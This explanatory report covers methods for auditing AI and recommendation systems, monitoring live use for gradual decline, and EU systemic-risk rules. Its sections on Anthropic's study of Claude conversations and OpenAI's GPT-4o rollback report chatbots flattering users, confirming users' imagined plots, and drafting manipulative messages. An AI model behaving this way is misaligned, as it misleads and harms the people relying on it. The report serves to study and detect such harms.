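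The website owners need both halves of the audit to check the 10% promise, because the 39.8% applies only to searches with a summary. If summaries appear in a share a of searches, and those searches would otherwise bring as many visits as the rest, the total loss is

a × 39.8%.

At a = 20% the loss is about 8%, so the company keeps its promise. It breaks the promise once summaries appear in more than about 25% of searches, even if their quality and readers' habits stay the same.

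### A sociotechnical audit step by step

Lam and colleagues tested their method on targeted advertising, in seven steps:

1. **Question.** Advertisers pay for targeting because they assume people respond better to ads chosen for them. The researchers asked whether that is true and how people react when the targeting stops.
2. **Recruitment.** Of 5,600 people who answered a short screening survey, 1,310 signed up. The researchers invited 600, aiming for a mix of races and genders. Of these, 402 completed the set-up and 244 finished the study. Participants received $10 for the set-up and for each of two surveys.
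3. **Browser tool.** Participants installed Intervenr, an extension that used ad-blocking software to detect ads, record them and replace them. They could inspect everything it had collected and delete what they didn't want to share. In a check on 150 web addresses, it captured about 80% of the ads.
4. **Baseline.** For a week, the tool recorded people's usual ads without changing anything. Participants then took the first survey.
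5. **Intervention.** The researchers paired participants at random. For the second week, each person saw the ads that their partner had received in the first.
6. **Outcome measures.** People rated from 1 to 7 how much the ads interested them and how well the ads represented them. They also indicated which ads they recognised, and the tool counted views and clicks.
7. **Analysis.** The researchers compared each person's answers after the two weeks, including answers about ads that the person had never been shown.

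Average interest fell from 3.89 for people's own ads to 2.74 for their partner's, and the rating for representation fell from 4.10 to 2.77. These results support the assumption behind targeting. But the surveys also suggested that people were getting used to their partner's ads, because their interest in them was about 17% higher after a week of seeing them. Lam and colleagues suggest that targeted ads may succeed partly because people see them repeatedly.

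The evidence for this second finding is weaker. In the researchers' overall statistical model, the change from the first week to the second significantly affected only recognition, not interest. Everyone switched ads in the same week, so there was no comparison group to show how ratings would have changed without the swap. Participants still saw their own ads on their phones, which the tool couldn't reach, and two weeks is too short to learn whether people would eventually like the new ads as much as the old ones.

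Advertisers often rely on clicks, but an auditor who did so here would have learned almost nothing. Participants clicked only 123 of about 315,000 ads, far too few to compare the two weeks.

### Two timelines on Twitter/X

*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger design to study Twitter/X in late 2023. The site offers two timelines, one selected by an algorithm and one showing posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. After a week of observation, an extension restricted each participant to one timeline, chosen at random, for the second week and to the other for the third. Each person therefore served as their own comparison, and a busy news week couldn't favour either timeline because about half the participants were using each.

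The analysis covered 243 people and 846,494 tweets. Links to news sites appeared in 0.94% of tweets in the algorithmic condition and 3.26% in the chronological one. People saw about 700 more tweets in the algorithmic week. The news sources in the algorithmic condition matched people's politics less and were less extreme than those in the chronological one, but their reliability didn't differ significantly. The researchers had expected the algorithm to favour sources that matched people's politics, partly because of earlier audits with simulated accounts.

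A reviewer could not have found any of this by reading these tweets one at a time, or by only asking the participants, whose trust in the news and views of the platform's bias hardly changed between the two timelines.

The choice of timeline may still affect attitudes, despite that stability. Opinions may take longer than a week to change, and any effect that carried over from the second week to the third would have made the timelines look more alike. The extension also controlled only part of what people saw, since two-thirds of the tweets in the observation week came from profiles and other pages outside both timelines. Wang and colleagues rated news by its source, so they would have missed an extreme article from a moderate newspaper.

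The intervention also lowered satisfaction, from 3.38 out of 5 in the observation week to 3.23 and 3.21 in the two restricted weeks, perhaps because people disliked losing the choice. An auditor who had compared normal use with only the algorithmic timeline might have blamed the algorithm for the drop.

### Simulated teenagers on TikTok

Some audits shouldn't use real participants. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of simulated accounts to study the advertising TikTok shows to children. One account in each pair had a stated age of 16 or 17, and the other 20 or 21. Both had the same gender, a German IP address and a single interest (beauty, fitness, gaming or politics).

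For a day, each account searched for its topic and watched, liked and bookmarked relevant videos. Then, for ten days in December 2025, it spent an hour a day on the main feed, engaging with videos that a language model judged to match the topic and skipping the rest. Another model sorted the videos afterwards, and its labels for the type of ad matched those of human annotators about 90% of the time. The researchers dropped the politics pair because its videos were too hard to classify, which left six accounts and 7,095 videos.

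The EU's Digital Services Act bans showing minors ads based on profiling, but it defines ads as only those that someone pays the platform to promote. TikTok showed 28 of these paid ads to the three younger accounts and 515 to the three older ones. Solarova and colleagues found no consistent sign that TikTok matched the paid ads to the minors' interests, although 28 ads are too few to be sure.

The definition doesn't cover videos that promote a creator's own brand or a brand that pays the creator directly. The younger accounts saw 237 such videos, 217 of which matched their interests. The table compares each account with the other two accounts in the same age group, which had different interests.

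| Interest | Minor: ads on this topic | Other minors | Adult: ads on this topic | Other adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 91.9% | 5.6% | 64.2% | 3.7% |
| Fitness | 88.9% | 5.2% | 91.8% | 24.6% |
| Gaming | 93.2% | 0% | 88.2% | 0.8% |

The pattern can arise without anyone deciding to target a child. TikTok recommends make-up videos to a girl who likes make-up, and some of those videos are promotions. A reviewer looking at just one would see a video that suits its viewer. Most of these promotions lacked the label that TikTok's rules require, so a strict reviewer could object to them individually. But better labelling wouldn't remove the pattern, because 13 of the 14 labelled promotions shown to minors also matched their interests. The girl would still receive advertising based on her profile, which the ban was meant to prevent.

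Solarova and colleagues say that ads shown to minors matched their interests five to eight times more strongly than formal ads matched adults' interests. That comparison exaggerates the role of age, since adults' informal ads also matched their interests closely. The researchers also don't report how many ordinary videos matched. If about 90% did, the promotions were no more personalised than the rest of the feed. Their significance tests treat every ad as independent, but each account is one observation, like each simulated market in the pricing experiments. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because the gaps are very wide for all three interests. No teenagers took part, so the audit can't show whether the promotions changed what anyone bought or how they felt.

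### What changes with chatbots

Auditors can use all four designs on chatbots, but each needs adjusting. Sending queries through the programming interface (API), as most benchmarks do, may test something different from what users get. For this reason, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) automated the public chat pages instead, with a limit of 150 queries every three hours to avoid burdening the companies. At that rate, 10,000 queries take more than eight days, and the company may update the model before the audit is finished.

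Some auditors build a copy of the chatbot instead, which is faster. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that a copy isn't meaningful unless the auditor knows the underlying model and the company's hidden instructions to it. The auditor also needs to check that the copy behaves like the original.

Memory is another reason to test the real product. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested five commercial agents whose programming interfaces lack the long-term memory that ordinary users get, so the researchers had to log in to simulated accounts by hand, solving CAPTCHAs and passing two-factor checks, before a program could take over. To test for effects of memory, an auditor must first build up a history in each account, much as the TikTok accounts were trained for a day.

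An auditor can go back and change a single reply in a simulated conversation, which isn't possible in a study of real people. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), researchers simulated long conversations about mental health, found the first seriously concerning reply and replaced it with a calmer one. The chatbot then behaved differently from how it had in the unaltered conversation for at least the next five exchanges. One bad reply can therefore affect several later ones, but a simulated patient can't show how a distressed person would have reacted.

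Donated histories are especially useful for auditing chatbots because they can show gradual changes in how someone uses the product. The 300 people in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used their right under EU data protection law to request their records, then donated 138,231 conversations, about 460 each. WildChat, a much larger public collection, averages fewer than two conversations per user, so it is little help in studying how any one person changes. But donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity to qualify, and people with the most sensitive conversations may be the least willing to share them.

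### Changing what chatbot users see

A browser extension can replace an ad without the advertiser's system reacting, but if it replaces a chatbot's reply, the chatbot's next answer may refer to something the user never saw, because the original reply is still in its record of the conversation. Auditors can more easily add something beside the reply or change a setting. For example, they could randomly assign people to use a chatbot with its memory on or off, as Wang and colleagues assigned people to existing timelines.

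In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) added warnings to the chatbot conversations of 45 people who used chatbots for at least an hour a day. Most used ChatGPT, and the rest used Claude or both. An extension sent each exchange to another model, by default one from a different company from the chatbot's, to check for problems such as overconfidence and flattery. The extension hid the warnings in the first week and showed them in the second. The model flagged about 43% of replies in the first week and 44% in the second.

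All but one participant agreed that the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. Their behaviour changed much less. They challenged the chatbot, checked a fact or asked for a source after 8.7% of flagged replies when the warnings were hidden and 10.8% when they were visible, a difference that could be due to chance. By the formula used earlier for colonoscopies, reliably testing a difference that small requires about 3,100 flagged replies in each week, and this study had about 1,000.

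Participants also reported seeking alternative viewpoints less often while the warnings were on. Some said they felt reassured when no warning appeared, so a tool meant to encourage checking may have partly replaced it, which would itself be a case of adaptation. But 26 of the 45 said two to three weeks later that they now verified answers more than before the study. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the warnings from other differences between the weeks. A group that never saw warnings would also have kept a model update from distorting the comparison, because both groups would have received the update at the same time.

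Correlation is harder for outsiders to measure because a chatbot writes each answer afresh, whereas people on Twitter/X see many of the same posts. Auditors can have every participant ask the same set of questions from their own account at the end of the study, then measure how similar the answers are. But a few hundred volunteers still can't show what millions of people read. A company can measure this much better by experimenting on its own users, as *The Washington Post* did before launching AI answers on its site in 2024. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses the newspaper's experiment, which assigned 10,922 readers to see AI answers above the search results and 26,639 to see the usual results alone. The answers made readers' collective attention more diverse and also increased how much information they had in common, so AI answers don't always narrow what a population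 reads.

AI agents that act for their users are harder to observe than chatbots. An agent that answers email or books travel may do most of its work on the company's servers, where a browser extension can't record it. An outsider would then need the user's activity logs, if the product provides them.

### Consent, access and speed

People who agree to share their ads or chats can't consent for everyone mentioned in them. A chat about a marriage, for instance, can reveal the spouse's secrets. Auditors should let participants delete material before anyone reads it, as Lam and colleagues did, and collect only what the research question requires. For example, an auditor studying whether people check answers more often may need to keep only a label for each message. About a quarter of the participants in the advertising audit deleted something, usually a handful of ads. Chat users might delete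 much more, and auditors should report how much.

Companies can also obstruct an audit. Terms of service often restrict automated browsing and simulated accounts, even for research. Solarova and colleagues relied on an exception in EU law for research on systemic risks, but auditors elsewhere may have no such protection. Lam and colleagues cite Facebook, which in 2021 disabled Ad Observatory, a project that collected the ads volunteers saw in their feeds.

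Auditing tools can break even when no one opposes them. Lam and colleagues expected changes to Google's Chrome browser to limit extensions like theirs, and a redesigned web page can stop an extension from finding the text it should record. *Social-Annotate* (2026) describes an extension that detects such changes, rewrites the affected parts and tests them in a live browser. A bigger gap is that desktop browser extensions miss people who go online only by smartphone, whom Lam and colleagues put at about 15% of American adults.

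Payments to participants are a small part of the cost. Lam's team paid the 244 people who finished about $7,300 in total, and Elangovan's paid up to $105 per person. Building the tool and helping people install it take more effort. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) discusses cooperative audits, in which the company knows about the audit and gives the auditor special access under rules that protect the auditor's independence. One model is the agreement with pymetrics, which gave the company no veto over the findings. Some auditors distrust such arrangements because they may make an audit less impartial.

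Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why am I seeing this* that long audits often produce outdated results. Their alternative lets ordinary users test a suspicion immediately by browsing as several invented people who differ mainly in one respect, such as age, and comparing the ads. This method does not show how the ads affect people.

Studies of real users can be fairly quick too. Agarwal and Sen registered their experiment on 9 January 2026 and posted the paper 12 weeks later, on 3 April. The TikTok researchers collected their data in December 2025 and presented it the following June. A company could replace a chatbot version in either period, but a finding about a product's design, such as a summary above the search results or a feed that mixes promotions with other videos, remains relevant until the company changes that design. Conventional compliance audits are often slow, and *Beyond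 the Checkbox* (2026) argues that they treat platforms as static systems. An auditor who keeps a working extension and a panel of willing participants can repeat a two-week test after a major update.

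## Monitoring live use for gradual decline

An outside auditor can repeat a two-week test after each major update, but a product's developer has records of every day in between. The records usually include the prompts, the replies, the model version, any ratings, and how long the user took to act on each reply. The developer can compare the same customer's behaviour in January and June without recruiting anyone. It can also keep a random group of users on an older version, which helps separate the effects of an update from those of a busy season.

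A developer can see from these records that someone approved a code change after 40 seconds, but not whether they understood it. Companies also delete conversations after a while, often for good privacy reasons. To detect a decline that takes a year, the developer has to save daily totals before deleting the conversations.

Most alarms respond to a single bad event, such as an outage or a banned output, so a slow decline may never set one off. Suppose reviewers start out spending 30 minutes on each code change, and that time falls by 1% every week. The drop is hard to notice from one week to the next, but after 40 weeks they spend only about 20 minutes (30 × 0.99⁴⁰).

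### Drift towards the boundary

Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial safety at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, thought that competitive pressure makes such declines likely. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he describes people at work as having some freedom in how they do a job, within limits set by what the company can afford, how much effort the staff can sustain, and what is safe. Managers try to cut costs and workers try to save effort, and both pressures move the work towards the limit of safety. People try small shortcuts all the time, and the ones that save money or effort tend to last.

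Backup defences can hide this drift, because breaching one has no visible effect while the others hold. Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies had overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry carried too many passengers, all of which made it less stable. Managers had also moved it to a route with a different type of berth and put the crew under time pressure, which changed how they docked. Each decision saved somebody time or money, and nobody could see how much of the safety margin the other decisions had already used.

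Rasmussen worked largely from accident investigations, which leave out companies that drifted and then recovered, so his account doesn't show how often drift ends in disaster. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation, which shows that his explanation is coherent but not that it describes most workplaces. His explanation is still a good guide to what a developer should track.

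| What happens in Rasmussen's account | Early indicator for an AI product |
|---|---|
| People find easier ways to do the job | Time spent on each check, and the share of AI answers that users accept without editing |
| Managers cut costs | Number of items per reviewer, and hours set aside for checking |
| One defence weakens while the others hide it | Share of planted errors that each check catches on its own |
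| People use up an added safety margin | Time spent on human checks before and after the company adds an automated one |
| Several departments make reasonable exceptions | Number of exceptions and standing approvals in force at once |
| A safety campaign wears off | The same measures one month and three months after training |

The fourth row comes from Rasmussen's warning that people often adapt to a wider safety margin, as drivers may do with anti-lock brakes. He thought it more promising to show people where the boundary is and let them practise near it. For code review, that would mean telling reviewers and managers that a real review takes about 20 minutes and showing them how close the current average is to that figure.

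None of these indicators proves that a guarantee has failed. Reviews may get shorter because the changes have become simpler, so the developer should compare changes of similar size and difficulty.

### A chart that adds up small falls

Suppose daily mean review time has a baseline of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of 3. A simple alarm might sound when a day's mean is below 21 minutes, three standard deviations under the baseline. If the true average falls to 27, most days will still be above 21, and the alarm will take about 44 days on average to sound.

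A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, responds faster because it adds up small shortfalls from day to day. If xₙ is the mean review time on day n, the running total is

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + (30 − xₙ) − 1.5), starting from S₀ = 0.

Each day adds the shortfall from 30 minutes, less an allowance of 1.5. While the true average is 30, the allowance pulls the total back towards zero. If the average falls to 27, the total rises by about 1.5 a day. The alarm sounds when it exceeds 12. Here is how that might look in the first eight days after such a fall:

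| Day | Mean review time (minutes) | Change in total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 25 | +3.5 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 29 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 26 | +2.5 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 30 | −1.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 25 | +3.5 | 8.0 |
| 7 | 27 | +1.5 | 9.5 |
| 8 | 25 | +3.5 | 13.0 (alarm) |

No day came close to 21 minutes. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends an allowance of half the fall the chart is meant to detect, because this gives the fastest detection for a given rate of false alarms. His formula for the average wait gives the figures for the two cumulative sums below. All the figures rest on the assumption that daily means follow a normal distribution.

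| Alarm | Average days to detect a fall to 27 minutes | Average days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One day below 21 minutes | 44 | 741 |
| One day below 21.75 minutes | 25 | 336 |
| Running total above 12 | 8 | 338 |
| Running total above 15 | 10 | 938 |

The chart with an alarm level of 12 gives about twice as many false alarms as the 21-minute rule. But a single-day rule with the same false alarm rate as the chart would still take 25 days to detect the fall. One false alarm in 338 working days is tolerable for one firm, but a vendor that runs a chart for each of 50 customers would get one about every seven working days and have to investigate each. Raising the alarm level to 15 would reduce that to one every 19 working days and delay detection by only two days.

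The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* shows that a single-day alarm is slightly faster than a time-weighted chart when the average suddenly falls by three standard deviations or more, which is why engineers often run both.

The calculation also assumes that each day is independent of the one before. Review times probably aren't, because a rushed week before a launch produces several days of short reviews in a row. In an example from Bourazas, a chart designed to produce one false alarm every 200 observations produces one every 38 when half of each day's deviation carries over to the next. The usual remedy is to model the normal pattern first, then chart only the differences from it.

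The baseline should come from a period when the guarantee held, and it has to stay fixed. A baseline that averages the last three months will follow the decline. A steady decline also takes longer to detect than a sudden drop. If review time fell by 0.1 minutes a day, the average would take 15 days to reach 28.5 minutes, where the total starts to rise steadily. Ignoring random variation, the alarm would sound on day 31, when the average was 26.9 minutes. This is still well above 20 minutes, so the firm would have time to act.

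Rasmussen also warned that no control system can perform better than the measurement it depends on. If managers make 30 minutes a target, reviewers can leave the page open while they do something else. The firm could instead plant known faults in changes waiting for review, remove any that reviewers miss before the changes go live, and chart the number missed. If reviewers normally miss two of 20 a week and the firm wants to detect a rise to four, Bourazas's formula for counts adds each week's misses minus 2.9 to a running total. Planting faults is slower than timing reviews but much harder to game.

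### What Anthropic found in Claude conversations

A chatbot maker has no measure as convenient as review time for testing a promise such as "our assistant helps you make your own decisions", and its employees shouldn't read millions of private conversations to test it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and two other institutions, used language models to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025.

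The study defines people as disempowered if their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts rarely show what someone truly values, so the study mainly measures disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation is of a kind that could lead to one of these outcomes. For example, someone who sends their partner whatever Claude writes risks acting against their own values, but may be happy with every message.

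The classification has four steps:

1. A small model discards conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rates the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. If the potential is at least moderate, it also looks for signs that the distortion occurred, such as regret.
3. The larger model describes the relevant behaviour in each conversation.
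4. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group without quoting anyone word for word.

The researchers see counts and summaries instead of conversations. The method comes from Anthropic's analysis tool Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues report in *Clio* that the tool recovered the mix of topics in an artificial dataset with 94% accuracy, and that an audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the resulting groups.

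| What could be distorted | Severe potential | Conversations with moderate or severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 7,200 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 7,883 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 13,172 | 1 in 5,600 |

The first column gives the rate of conversations with severe potential for harm. Futurism misread its figure of one in 1,300 as the share of conversations that "led to reality distortion". The last column is closer to measured harm, though it relies on what users wrote in the same conversation. Sharma and colleagues consider it a lower bound, because people who regret following Claude's advice may not return to say so.

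Classification errors could also make the figures too high. In validation, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, so a person might have rated some of the "severe" cases moderate. Even a tiny error rate matters when severe cases are so rare. The 1-in-1,300 rate amounts to about 1,140 conversations. If the process wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those 1,140 would be mistakes.

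Many of the conversations about beliefs contained faulty outputs, most commonly flattering agreement. When some users described elaborate plots against them, Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". A competent reviewer would reject that reply, so an output-level test could catch it.

Conversations about actions are closer to structural harm. In these, Claude most often wrote complete messages or plans for the user to follow. A reviewer would normally accept one draft of a text to a girlfriend, but in some conversations Claude supplied the wording for 50 to 100 exchanges in a row, and the user asked each time what to send next. Some of these drafts came with advice on manipulation, which a reviewer would reject, but the user would depend on Claude even without that advice. Action distortion was the rarest kind at the severe level but the most common when moderate cases were included.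 A developer who tracked only severe cases would therefore give the lowest priority to the pattern whose outputs look most benign.

The study examined each conversation separately, so it would miss someone who hands over one decision per conversation, every day for a year. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards also work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. It suggests studying users instead, which would require linking each person's conversations and increase the risk to privacy.

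To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues needed older data than Anthropic normally keeps, so they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, especially from about June. This was partly because risky topics such as relationships became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics.

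This rise doesn't establish that Claude became more disempowering. The people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have grown more comfortable discussing personal problems. If better models make fewer basic mistakes for users to complain about, personal conversations will also make up more of the rated sample. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new models, but it continued for months instead of appearing all at once. A developer could avoid much of this uncertainty by classifying a random sample of conversations every week and keeping the counts. Whenever it changed the classifier, it would also need to reclassify some old conversations, with users' consent.

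### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that before the release, offline tests, which score a model's answers to prepared questions, generally looked good. In a comparison of the two versions among a small number of real users, people seemed to like the new one. Some expert testers, however, felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no release test for it and hadn't specifically asked the testers to look for it.

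OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use had made it clear that something was wrong, and that night staff changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The cause seems to have been a combination of changes involving memory, fresher data and user feedback, each of which had looked beneficial. During training, a model learns to produce replies that earn higher scores, and the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those scores. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. Testing each change separately could not rule out such a combined effect.

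OpenAI reports that some of the resulting outputs encouraged anger and impulsive actions. A reviewer could have recognized each of these replies as bad on its own. To that extent, the episode was an ordinary gap in output-level testing, which OpenAI could have filled with better test prompts.

Excessive praise is harder to catch this way. A warm reply to a business plan can pass review because the reviewer often can't tell whether the plan will succeed. Suppose half of users' plans are good, and a chatbot praises 95% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. A praised plan then has a 76% chance of being good (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30)). If an update makes the chatbot praise 90% of the bad plans too, that chance drops to 51%, and the user learns almost nothing from praise. A tester can measure this by setting a limit on how often flawed plans may receive praise, then submitting sound and deliberately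 flawed versions of the same plan.

OpenAI announced several changes to its release process. It said it would:

- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when user comparisons look good
- add tests for sycophancy
- give more weight to expert testers' impressions
- sometimes let volunteers try a new version first
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations

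OpenAI made these commitments within days of the rollback, so they aren't evidence of how it has handled later releases. An outsider could ask OpenAI for an example of a release it delayed because its testers had doubts.

OpenAI found the problem within days because the change was abrupt. The same shift, spread over several updates, could have been much harder to see. If a developer compares each version only with the one before and accepts a 3% increase in flattering replies each time, five updates can raise the total by 16%. The developer should also compare every new version with a fixed older one.

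### Measures that improve as a guarantee fails

User satisfaction was one of the signals that misled OpenAI, and the Claude study shows why it can mislead. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of distortion. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude wrote that "it wasn't me". Only some people give ratings, and they rate whole conversations, so the data don't show that the risky replies themselves earned the higher ratings.

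After the rollback, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Asking users again after a few weeks should reveal some regrets, but it won't help with people who still hold a false belief. In the Claude data, conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief kept their above-average ratings. To detect such beliefs, the developer needs questions with known answers.

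Training a model on people's preferences may not solve the problem either. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations designed to invite disempowering replies. They used the 360 most likely to produce such replies as test prompts and generated up to 32 replies to each. They then selected the replies that scored highest on a preference model, which predicts what people will like and is used to train chatbots. This preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but selecting by its scores barely changed how common disempowering replies were. The prompts were artificial and the model that judged the replies was inconsistent, so the result is weak evidence about everyday use. Still, it suggests that developers can't assume their usual training will correct a slow decline.

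Other common measures are just as ambiguous.

| Apparent improvement | How the guarantee could be failing | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| People use the product more | They can no longer manage without it | Run a withdrawal test |
| Users accept more of its suggestions | They have stopped reading them | Plant errors and count how many users accept |
| Staff overrule it less often | They have lost the skill or confidence to disagree | Count only cases where the system is known to be wrong |
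| Fewer people complain | They don't know they can, or have given up | Contact a random sample |

Each of these could also be a good sign. Staff should overrule a system less often if it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a loan system's error rate falls from 10% to 5% and officers overrule half of its errors throughout. Overrides fall from 5% of decisions to 2.5%, even though the officers are as careful as before. If overrides instead fall to 1%, the officers are correcting only a fifth of the errors. The developer can't tell these cases apart just by counting overrides, so it needs experts to recheck a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody questioned.

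## What systemic-risk rules ask companies to assess

Developers can usually choose whether to look for slow declines or run the other tests described so far. Two EU laws limit that choice by requiring some large companies to assess systemic risks. The AI Act uses the term for risks from the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) uses it for risks from the largest online platforms and search engines. Scientists who advise governments use it in a third sense. Whether anyone has to assess a harm that comes from benign outputs depends on which meaning applies.

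### Three meanings of one term

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, defines systemic risks as those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. This definition doesn't require a faulty output, so it can cover harm from benign ones. The report discusses two such risks, disruption of the labour market and loss of human autonomy. Loss of autonomy includes automation bias, the tendency to trust AI outputs without enough scrutiny, as when a reviewer approves code without reading it. But the report has no legal force and doesn't recommend particular policies.

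Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on a model.

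Harm from benign outputs can meet all of these conditions, but a company can use the word "specific" to argue that a risk doesn't count if weaker models could cause it too. The risk that reviewers stop understanding their firm's code is a good candidate, because this happens only if a model can write much of the code. Models from 2022 could already help university applicants write similar essays, so that risk is a poor candidate.

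The EU's Digital Services Act lists effects that companies must consider as systemic risks, but it doesn't define the term. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. A chatbot is covered only if the Commission designates it or a service it belongs to. The listed effects include harm to people's physical and mental well-being, even when no single piece of content is unlawful, so companies must consider harm from benign outputs if a designated service contributes to it.

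| Harm from benign outputs | Safety report | AI Act's rules for advanced models | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve AI-written code they don't understand | Inside | Arguably inside, if only an advanced model could cause it | Outside, because a coding assistant is neither a platform nor a search engine |
| Similar hiring models reject the same people everywhere | Outside if the models are specialised, like those of pymetrics | Outside for the same reason | Outside, unless a designated platform does the screening |
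| Accurate search summaries cost news sites their readers | Inside | Arguable | Inside, as a possible harm to media pluralism |
| A feed of harmless videos keeps teenagers up at night | Outside, unless general-purpose AI runs the feed | Outside, with the same exception | Inside |

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but companies don't have to follow most of them yet. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a proposal that would delay them from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 but leave the rules for advanced models unchanged.

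### The assessment in the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, without specifying how. Independent experts filled in the details in a voluntary code. Its chapter on safety and security, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, describes an assessment that a company must complete before it puts a model on the EU market:

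1. **Identify.** The company lists the systemic risks its model could pose and writes scenarios for how each might occur.
2. **Analyse.** It gathers outside information, tests the model, works out the paths to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The company also has to keep monitoring the model after release.
3. **Set acceptance criteria.** It describes in advance how it will judge whether each risk is acceptable. It must include a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail.
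4. **Decide.** It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.
5. **Report.** It sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a justification of its decision and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

Companies must always assess four risks:

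- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

Bengio and colleagues also discuss all four of these subjects, but under malicious use and malfunctions. Neither of the two risks they call systemic is on the Code's mandatory list. A company could therefore assess every mandatory risk without asking how its model affects jobs or people's ability to manage without it. For example, gradual dependence on an honest chatbot wouldn't count as harmful manipulation, because nobody is strategically distorting anyone's beliefs.

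Societal risks can still be included at the first step, when the company has to list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health, economic security, non-discrimination and democratic processes. The company then considers features that make a risk more likely to be systemic, such as whether it grows with the number of users, sets off chain reactions or is hard to reverse. It also considers possible sources of risk, including the model's interactions with other AI systems and its tendency to collude with them. Harms from correlation, composition and adaptation fit these features well, but the company decides which risks on its list are systemic.

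### Applying the Code to the coding assistant

Suppose the company that develops the model behind a coding assistant takes this seriously. It identifies a risk to economic security and describes a scenario in which thousands of firms can't repair their own software when the model is unavailable. For the analysis, it uses the comprehension audits described earlier to interview people who approve code changes at a random sample of customers. Its criterion is that they can explain at least 95% of the changes they approved, and it adds a safety margin by acting if the share falls to 97%.

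If the figure from the interviews is 90%, the company can't release the next version as planned. It might cap the number of changes the assistant submits, then test again. It would also list in its report the conditions that would invalidate a later pass, such as a version that writes changes twice as long.

The Code permits all of this but doesn't clearly require it. A less careful company could decide at the first step that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities and stop there. It would have to describe in its report how it identified risks, so the AI Office could challenge the decision, but only if someone there noticed the omission.

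The required evidence also suits tests of individual outputs better than tests of structural harms. For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. Five answers about dangerous chemicals could help an official interpret a test of a model's refusals, but five correct code changes would reveal nothing about the people reviewing them. Similarly, companies must give independent evaluators free access to their models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They don't have to hand over records of how customers use those models, although the Code suggests analysing usage logs and supporting outside research as ways to monitor a model.

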